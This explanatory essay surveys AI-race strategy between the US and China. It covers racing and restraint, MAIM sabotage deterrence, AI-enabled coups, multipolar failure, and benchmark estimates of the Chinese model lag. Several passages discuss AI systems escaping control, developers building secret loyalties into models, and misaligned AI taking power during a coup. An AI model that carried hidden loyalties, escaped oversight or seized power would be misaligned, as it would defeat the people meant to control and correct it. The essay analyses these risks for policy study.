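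Some Chinese companies do say they want AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. It also cites a 1 trillion yuan commitment by the Bank of China and travel warnings to Chinese AI leaders. The warnings count against the argument of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who treated the free movement of researchers as a sign that no race was under way. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the real gap between China and America is between creativity and imitation, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race*. That suggests he wants to do more than follow, but it doesn't show that he is racing. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, begins its account of the contest with a phase in which both states pursue AGI.

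Alibaba's statement refutes the idea that only American companies want AGI. It is harder to tell what the Chinese government wants. The state may be investing in AI to spread it through industry, which is the aim of the AI+ programme. It also held up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government determined to reach AGI first would be unlikely to do unless it cared more about building its own chip industry. But China's apparent restraint may only reflect its shortage of chips, and outsiders might not see a secret project. Rendall and his co-authors therefore limit their claim to what China says and does in public.

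Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about American companies is stronger. They already have reason to hurry because they compete with each other, so their speed isn't good evidence that the two countries are racing.

Believing in a race can also make one more likely. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes how American technology controls and China's responses reinforce each other. As the United States tries harder to hold back Chinese AI, China looks for ways to put pressure on the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Even if the race began as an American story, each government now has to deal with the other's response to it.

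### If China does not hold back

The obvious objection is that an American slowdown would give the lead to a less careful rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not really answer this. They decline to say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens, though their scores imply that it should, because racing scores 1 in that case and not racing scores 0. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that refrains from racing makes its rival less likely to race.

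That is plausible, but they support it with reasoning about incentives, not with examples of a rival that slowed down. ChinaTalk's prediction that Chinese developers would slow somewhat too offers their claim only limited support, because it is based on China's dependence on American models, not on trust. Chinese developers would have less reason to slow down if that dependence faded.

None of these authors argues that the United States should stop alone while China continues. Their position is closer to Amodei's than it first appears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as refusing to slow a country's own developers while trying to slow its rivals'. Their paper lists Amodei as an advocate of racing because of his earlier writing, but he now rejects the first part of that policy and wants American companies to slow down as well. The remaining disagreement is about whether trying to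 hold China back makes an agreement easier or harder to reach.

Rendall and colleagues also propose that the United States share what it learns about alignment, which it could do alone while giving up little of its lead. No country gains if its rival loses control of an AI system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI is a harder case, because methods that make a system obey its developers could also make it a more reliable weapon.

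### How much depends on losing control

Amadori et al. find that people who expect superintelligence to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction largely agree about how quickly AI will advance and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will accept the 10% risk and build. It would hold back only if an agreement or some other assurance brought the chance of China building below 10%.

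By the same reasoning, the safer a government thinks the technology is, the more certain it must be of its rival's restraint before it will hold back itself. If the chance of losing control were 1%, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 99% sure that China would not build. If the chance were 40%, being a little over 60% sure would be enough.

Nobody has a reliable figure for that risk, and Katzke and Futerman do not offer one. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and his co-authors cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But AI could seek power and fail to get it, so this isn't an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. We also can't infer from the attack on Hugging Face how likely AI systems are to escape control for good.

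Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that four of the five catastrophes they consider could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted. Someone could use it to dominate the world, or a frightened rival could start a preventive war. A rapid series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors were doing so. These risks weaken the objection that the case against racing depends entirely on people losing control of AI. But the fear that someone will use AI to dominate the world is also the main reason people give for racing. If AI is easy to control, a government that trusts itself more than its rival may see this danger as a reason to build advanced AI first.

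## Whether several comparable powers are safer than one

People who want several comparable powers do not trust any single government or company to build advanced AI alone. They fear that whoever got far enough ahead could rule everyone else, and they would rather have rivals strong enough to resist each other. Their critics answer that each additional developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake.

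Arguments for several comparable powers are mostly about the danger that people will deliberately use AI to take over a country or the world, while arguments against are mostly about accidents, terrorism and loss of control. Both sides could be right, and the choice would then depend on which danger is greater.

### Seizing power with AI

Amadori and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a singleton, a world in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level and can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI system. A singleton need not be bad, but a bad one would be very hard to remove.

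Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) how a small group could take over a single country. Anthropic's point about repression, that AI could free a government from needing people's cooperation, applies to coups too, in democracies as well as in China. There are three main ways such a coup could happen:

- A head of state or of a company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person alone.
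- A developer builds a secret loyalty into systems that the army or the government later depends on.
- A few people keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Competition helps most against plots that depend on exclusive access to the best models. If several developers sell equally good models, a legislature or a newspaper can use one to detect and resist a plot that relies on another. Competition also helps somewhat against secret loyalties built into a model, because a government can have one company's system inspect another's. It helps much less against a president who already commands an automated army.

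Where competitors are based affects whether they can help against a coup. Congress could turn to a second American company for help against an American coup, but it could hardly turn to a Chinese developer. A close Chinese rival protects other countries from American domination, and American developers protect them from Chinese domination, but foreign rivals don't protect people from their own rulers. Someone who mainly fears an American coup could therefore want both strong competition among American companies and a large American lead over China.

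Preventing coups might also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. One participant in the discussion under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them. They couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems in check, so misaligned AI could take power for itself.

### Rivals that find each other's faults

A company's competitors understand its technology and would gain from exposing its mistakes. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for dangerous behaviour and published what they found. But rivals can test only the models they can access, and the most dangerous model may be one that a company is still using only internally.

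Several developers might also make different mistakes. If one company's AI escaped control, systems with other designs might still work and could help contain it. This is a good argument if the designs really differ. However, a 2025 study of language models by Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

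Exam mistakes are only indirect evidence about whether AI systems would escape control in the same way. Still, leading developers use similar methods and much of the same data, and distillation could pass an American model's faults on to a Chinese one. Two developers would offer more protection if they worked independently than if they copied each other.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known plan for keeping rival powers in balance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a great power to try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the first power would be in danger whether or not the rival kept control of the system.

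They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. Under MAIM a state does not wait for an attack. It threatens to disable a rival's project before the rival can finish it, with measures that grow steadily more severe:

1. Spying on developers' staff, messages and buildings.
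2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil a training run, tamper with a model's weights or make chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat works only if each state can recognise a dangerous project in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors would have states watch above all for an "intelligence recursion", the extreme form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does all the research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Like Aschenbrenner, they think this could fit a decade of development into a year.

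States would also have to distinguish such a project from a data centre that only runs chatbots. They would rely on spies at first and later, if rivals agreed, on inspections. One speculative idea is to have AI systems inspect a site's code and report only whether the site complies with the rules, so that the inspecting country learns no secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to build data centres far from cities and to agree in advance on what each step of escalation means.

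Governments would also have to avoid making their data centres invulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in a 1972 treaty so that each stayed open to retaliation. This conflicts with the push for better security at AI companies, a main demand of people who want a large American lead. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers MAIM should oppose the very highest level of security. If China could not see into American projects or disrupt them by hacking, it might turn to missiles.

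### The objections to MAIM

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. AI research, by contrast, becomes more automated gradually. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that a country could approach recursive self-improvement in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. (The institute has long warned that superintelligence could escape control.) Developers often can't predict what their own next model will do, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would find the developers' progress even harder to judge.

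Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout, but a rival might not notice that the last human researcher had stopped making decisions.

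Even a clear red line is hard to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that following a rival's progress is harder than MAIM assumes. MIRI finds the proposed remedy circular. A state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see without inspections. MIRI also considers it plausible that a recursion would finish before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Their second point is fair, but it does not show that MAIM would work.

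Sabotage may also only delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected just 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. A developer whose training run went wrong could resume from a saved copy. In the war games MIRI's author attended, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, and both carried on more slowly.

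If sabotage only delays a project, the threat of it may not deter anyone. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't have to stop a project to be useful. It would make the riskiest methods more expensive, and a government that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. Even a delay has value if safety researchers mainly need time, though careful work would be difficult while two nuclear powers were attacking each other's computers.

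The worst outcome would be an unplanned war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if developers learned to resist hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows how a state would react to an attack on its data centres, or whether AI scientists would be lawful targets in wartime. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence, and argue that agreed steps of escalation would make the race less volatile.

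Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for deterrence. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works. These are one analyst's guesses, but they help readers see which step they disagree about, and a form of deterrence that a careful reviewer gives a 75% chance of failing is too unreliable to plan on.

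One of his reasons for doubt is that China has little incentive to attack if it expects to copy each American advance within months. Export controls that widen the gap could make sabotage more attractive, since Chinese developers with too few chips might be unable to compete even if they had the same models.

Some researchers want stability between rivals without threats of sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also rely on resilience, and aim to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to strike first. That would reduce the risk of war, but it wouldn't stop a careless developer from losing control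 of its AI.

Comparable strength might also make an agreement easier to reach. The United States proposed international control of nuclear technology in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. The same reasoning supports Salib's view that China won't sign a deal that keeps it in second place.

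### Openness as a check on power

MAIM is a plan for a few governments, whereas supporters of open weights want anyone with suitable hardware to have a capable model. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote in 2024 that open models on consumer hardware are a hedge against a future in which servers controlled by a few people mediate most human thought.

Chinese developers make a similar case. MiniMax founder Yan Junjie told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that no single organisation would monopolise AI, partly because open models were approaching the best closed ones. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned at the same event that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese companies have an interest in saying this because openness wins them users abroad, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives.

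Access to the same model doesn't give everyone equal power, however. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a country's strength to depend on both how good its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. If everyone had the same model, the five American companies that own over 70% of the world's AI compute could still run about fourteen copies for every one that Chinese companies could run on their 5%. Open weights therefore protect people better against a company that wants to control what they can read or ask than against an army with millions of AI workers.

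Freely available AI models give terrorists the same access as everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if attackers could use it to cause a catastrophe. They think much of AI should be restricted on these grounds. An engineered virus, for example, could spread long before anyone had a vaccine. Power and water systems may run faulty software for years because operators can't switch them off, whereas a browser's developers can repair it within days.

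People who favour several powers disagree about how widely advanced AI should spread. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", yet they want governments to track every advanced chip and keep the weights of dangerous models out of terrorists' hands. Threats of sabotage may restrain a government that could lose cities and data centres, but not a small group that has already downloaded a model. A world with two or three well-guarded powers is very different from one in which everyone has the same weights, so evidence that one is safe doesn't show that the other is.

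### More developers, more chances to fail

Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of acting recklessly enough to cause a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the risk rises from 5% to 9.75%. For *n* developers the risk is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten.

This calculation assumes that each developer's risk is independent of the others'. In practice, developers share methods, and a widely used but faulty safety technique could fail everywhere at once. The table compares three cases. In the middle one, a shared fault has a 2.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each developer's separate risk brings its total to 5%.

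| Number of developers | Risks independent | About half the risk shared | All the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 7.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 24.8% | 5% |

If developers' failures are correlated, it is less likely that at least one developer fails but much more likely that all of them fail together. Two developers that each have a 5% chance of failing will both fail 0.25% of the time if their risks are independent, and about 2.6% of the time if they share half their risk. Correlation is an advantage if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. But if one sound system could contain the others, correlation removes most of the benefit of having several. The argument for different designs therefore depends on whether a good AI system could stop a bad one.

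The number of developers may also change how careful each of them is. A monopolist might take its time, or it might become secretive and complacent. Two developers that each pose a 5% risk are together safer than a monopolist that poses a risk above 9.75%. But competition could also make developers less careful. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was defeat. By contrast, before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept only a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere. Ten developers that all kept to his limit would together pose a risk of about 0.003%, so their number would hardly matter.

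Removing the Chinese competition would still leave several American developers. If each company carried a 5% risk, five American companies alone would bring the total risk to 22.6%, and adding six Chinese companies would raise it to 43%. If the risks are that high, the American companies are already a serious danger to one another and to everyone else. These percentages are illustrations, but they show why someone worried mainly about accidents might want fewer developers in both countries, not only in China.

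### When the most optimistic developer decides

More developers can increase the danger even if they are all careful and well-meaning. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several parties share the same goals, each can act alone in a way that affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether acting would do good. The party with the most optimistic estimate effectively decides for everyone, and that estimate is likely to be too optimistic.

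Publishing a dangerous model's weights is a clear example, because nobody can take them back. Suppose the true value of publication is −1, and each developer's estimate of it has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one developer reaches that conclusion is 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

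Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that each party should give weight to others' decisions not to act in the same position. This is reasonable advice for researchers who share a goal, but a company may suspect that its rival is holding back for commercial reasons. Sharing test results would help by making the estimates less independent, although in one formal model of races, teams can become more reckless when they know more about each other's progress.

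The same reasoning applies to sabotage. Under MAIM, a project can expect an attack if even one rival considers it too dangerous, so the most frightened government decides whether an attack happens. Each additional country able to attack therefore makes a mistaken attack more likely, just as each additional developer makes a mistaken release more likely. This is a reason to think two powers could deter each other more safely than ten.

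### Losing control without a rebellion

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described another danger in a 2021 essay on what he called multipolar failure. In his story, companies gradually hand their management to AI because it is faster and cheaper, and those that keep people in charge lose business. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, and people understand less and less of what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live, such as drinking water and breathable air.

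This can happen even if every AI system does just what its company built it to do. Fixing one company would not help, because another would take over its business. Critch concluded that researchers have to study how whole groups of people and AI systems behave, as well as whether each system is aligned.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the same erosion of control, even though they favor having several comparable powers. They add that it could also happen in armies, because a force without AI would lose to a force with it. Each decision to automate would make sense at the time, and switching the systems off would become too disruptive. Their own deterrence plan wouldn't prevent this, because there is no single project to sabotage. Rivals that test each other's models wouldn't find the problem either, because it can arise without any model misbehaving.

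Governments can limit competition at home, for example by requiring a person to approve certain decisions. They are less likely to adopt such a rule if they think it would help a rival country's companies or army. A single power with no rivals would not face that pressure, and neither would several powers that agreed on the same rule. Critch's argument therefore counts against uncontrolled competition, but it doesn't show that one power should rule everyone.

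Bostrom is similarly gloomy in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If many parties owned AI that could do any job, they could copy digital workers so cheaply that human wages would fall below what people need to live, though people who owned capital might still be rich. In the longer run, competition could favour whatever worked best over anything that people or other minds enjoyed, and leave a productive economy with nobody in it to benefit.

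He also doubted that several powers would stay comparable, because a later breakthrough could put one far ahead, or they could merge their authority through a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect the standoff they describe to last for decades either. Having several powers may therefore gain time without settling who eventually controls the technology.

### The facts in dispute

Whether people prefer a large lead, restraint or several comparable powers depends heavily on how hard they think it will be to keep advanced AI under control. Amodei and the opponents of racing both fear that it will be hard, whereas many supporters of several powers worry more about who will control it. If control turned out to be easy, a coup would be a bigger danger than an accident, and the case for several powers would be the strongest of the three.

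Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a small lead can become decisive, partly because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, could turn those months into an enormous gap. Amadori and colleagues describe another school of thought, the replacement doctrine, whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone military dominance or causing extinction. If they are right, staying ahead matters much less than governments think.

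How much harm one bad system can do depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If defenders with comparable models can contain it, several powers are safer than one, and open weights do more good. If a single virus or escaped system could cause a catastrophe before anyone responded, each additional developer would add serious risk.

The three groups make different assumptions about what a rival does when the other side slows down. Those who favor keeping a lead assume China would continue at close to full pace. Opponents of racing expect it to slow down too if it trusts the United States. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect it to hold back only if it fears sabotage.

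All of these arguments also depend on how well governments can see each other's AI projects. A government that knew its rival had stopped could stop as well, and one that could detect a rival's recursive self-improvement early might deter it. A government that can do neither has to rely on a lead whose size it may not know, or hope that its rival is taking precautions it cannot see.

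## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates published in late 2026 put the American lead at two to nine months. Analysts mostly agree on which models are best, but disagree on which tests to trust and how to convert test scores into a lead in months.

The gap is the time between an American model reaching a given level and a Chinese model matching it. A Chinese model from July that equals an American one from January is six months behind, even if American companies have released a much better model since.

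### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3.1

Epoch AI finds that every model to lead its Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. The index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Some Chinese accounts describe a faster catch-up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and only two to three months behind after it. Epoch's measurements suggest that the gap was smaller than he thinks before the breakthrough and larger than he thinks after it.

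DeepSeek's release list dates V3 to 26 December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025. A calculation by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* put V3 about level with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model nearly ten months older. R1 was much closer to the frontier, with a score of 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's o3-mini, which came out eleven days after R1, scores 141.0, and Grok 3, which xAI announced in February, scores 138.7. The margins of error are a couple of points either way, so the three are hard to tell apart. Mistral's Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scores only 134.9, so the lead over China is held by American companies rather than Western companies in general.

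R1 was much weaker at agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and works through many steps. CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, later ran it on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. R1 fixed 25% of them, while OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, fixed 63%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, R1 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The company reported that it scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5. Mint's *What is Kimi AI?* notes that the model did not repeat this success on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. CAISI judged it the best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August, and weaker on agentic tasks than GPT-5 and even Claude Opus 4. On the ECI, it scores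 between o4-mini and o3, both of which OpenAI had released almost seven months earlier.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. In its technical report, the company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best American systems. CAISI (2026) estimated a gap of about eight months, which would put V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5.

In early summer 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored so close to the leading American models that Western analysts began to doubt their usual view that China was at least six months behind (Chen, 2026, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*). Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. A day later, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5, an American model released five weeks earlier. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed Fable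 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall (Digital Trends, *New open-weight AI from China is toppling the best of OpenAI*).

DeepSeek's next important release was a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, on 10 September. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports the company's claim that it beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks and two leading American models on some. DeepSeek updated the model in October, and it was still handling heavy traffic on 1 December, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored less than a point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on command-line tasks, but nobody outside the company had checked this result when news.at published *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. By late November, K3.1 Pro was the strongest Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index, but Anthropic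 had already released Claude Fable 5.2.

### Measuring ability

Epoch and CAISI both borrow a method from exam design called item response theory. Counting correct answers is a poor way to compare pupils who sat different papers. An examiner can compare them by estimating two things together, how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance *p* that the model solves the task is:

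*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The researchers look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures. Epoch's version uses a model's total score on each benchmark and also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models of similar ability (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In both versions, an easy test that every good model passes has little effect on how the top models rank.

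CAISI reports ability in points, and each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight. The table shows six of them.

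| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

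V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including SMT 2025. The eight-month gap comes mostly from the bottom three rows. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used are not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 behind on the private one.

That pattern suggests that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests, but it may also arise because the public benchmarks in the table are mostly easier, and models that all score above 90% can't differ by much. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI drew from challenges on a public website, and this is evidence that tuning isn't the whole explanation. Both explanations are probably partly right.

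### What 2.7% means

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models by their ratings on Arena (formerly LMArena), a site that uses a formula from chess to turn users' votes into points. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points. The best Chinese model was 2.7% behind, and the gap had "effectively closed", according to the report as quoted by China Daily.

A 2.7% difference is about 39 points here. The rating formula gives the chance that voters prefer the leader:

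1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

The leader would win about 56% of comparisons, a real but modest advantage. Expressing the lead as a percentage of Arena ratings makes it look even smaller, but that percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. If the site added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the percentage lead would fall to 1.6% with no change in the votes.

A small difference in votes can also represent many months of work, because both models can handle many of the things people ask a chatbot, and most voters can't tell whether a long proof or a complicated program is correct. Percentage differences on other scales are no more reliable as a guide to time. GPT-5.5 scores only 5.5% higher than GPT-5 on the ECI, yet OpenAI released it eight and a half months later.

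China Daily reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, down from 15% early in the year. But three weeks later, an updated version of that model scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's new index, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

### A change of test

In April 2026 the best Chinese models trailed GPT-5.5 by six points on Artificial Analysis' weighted average of benchmark scores, according to its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and by July Kimi K3 had cut the gap to three. Artificial Analysis' staff choose the weights, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns a quarter each to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category.

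On 28 October Artificial Analysis replaced most of the public questions in its Intelligence Index and gave more weight to practical agentic work. Tests that were private or had hidden answers now made up 60% of the score. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model widened from three points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The models had not changed, so the older version of the index had hidden much of the difference between them.

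PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to lead the index with 65 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap between the American and Chinese models was 15 points wider in November than on the old index. Nine of those points came from the new tests and six from changes in the models' relative performance, with almost all of the six due to Fable 5.2.

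Kimi K3.1 Pro still led on one of the new index's nine tests, the command-line benchmark. Artificial Analysis gave it 67%, slightly more than Moonshot had claimed. This confirmed Kimi's strength in the kind of work Moonshot advertises, and it means the new tests didn't lower Chinese models' scores across the board. On a set of hard academic questions, Kimi scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

### From points to months

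Analysts who agree on the scores can still estimate different lags. The table shows how much the estimate for a single model varies with the measure used.

| Model | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by yaroslavvb | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own estimate | 3 to 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | About 1.5 |
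| Kimi K3 | ECI, calculated by scaling01 from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Both Artificial Analysis figures come from the older index, which relied more on public tests. In the version that scaling01 criticised in July, agentic tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong, carried 58% of the weight. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. On the ECI, which covers more kinds of work, the gap is about three times as long.

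Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, and eight points lower. This is close to a comparison of China and the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because the top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gain should take more than six months.

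The average gap in points is the difference in score between an open model and the best closed model at the time. The average gap in months is how much earlier the first closed model at least as good as the open one came out. Because the top score rises in jumps, that earlier model often scored higher than the open one.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April, five months after an American model first passed that level. OpenAI's models had stayed near 150 since August 2025, and then Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 in November. Three days after K2.6's release, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, almost eight points higher, which is about six months of progress at the usual rate. This estimate is a month longer than the measured lag because Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level by two points, which add to the gap in points but not to the lag in time.

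This helps explain why the lag can be shorter than the points imply, though it may not account for all of the difference. Moonshot's K2.5, from January, was almost six months behind by the same method, so an average of four months looks low. Small errors in a score can also change the estimated lag a great deal. If K2.6's true score were 150, it would match GPT-5 and its lag would be more than eight months.

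These figures all describe past gaps, but a government that wants to know how long it will have a new capability before its rival does needs a forecast of when the rival will match today's best model. Scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI. If recent trends continue, Chinese developers should reach that level between eight and a half and 11 months after Mythos appeared in April 2026. The forecast is uncertain, but it shows that Chinese developers could take much longer to match today's best model than the past gap of five months suggests.

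### Cyberattacks

The gap in cyber capability matters more for safety than most other gaps, because it limits the time defenders have to repair their software. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's testing body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open and closed models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This is some of the best evidence that Chinese models were catching up, because one team took both measurements and had no product to sell.

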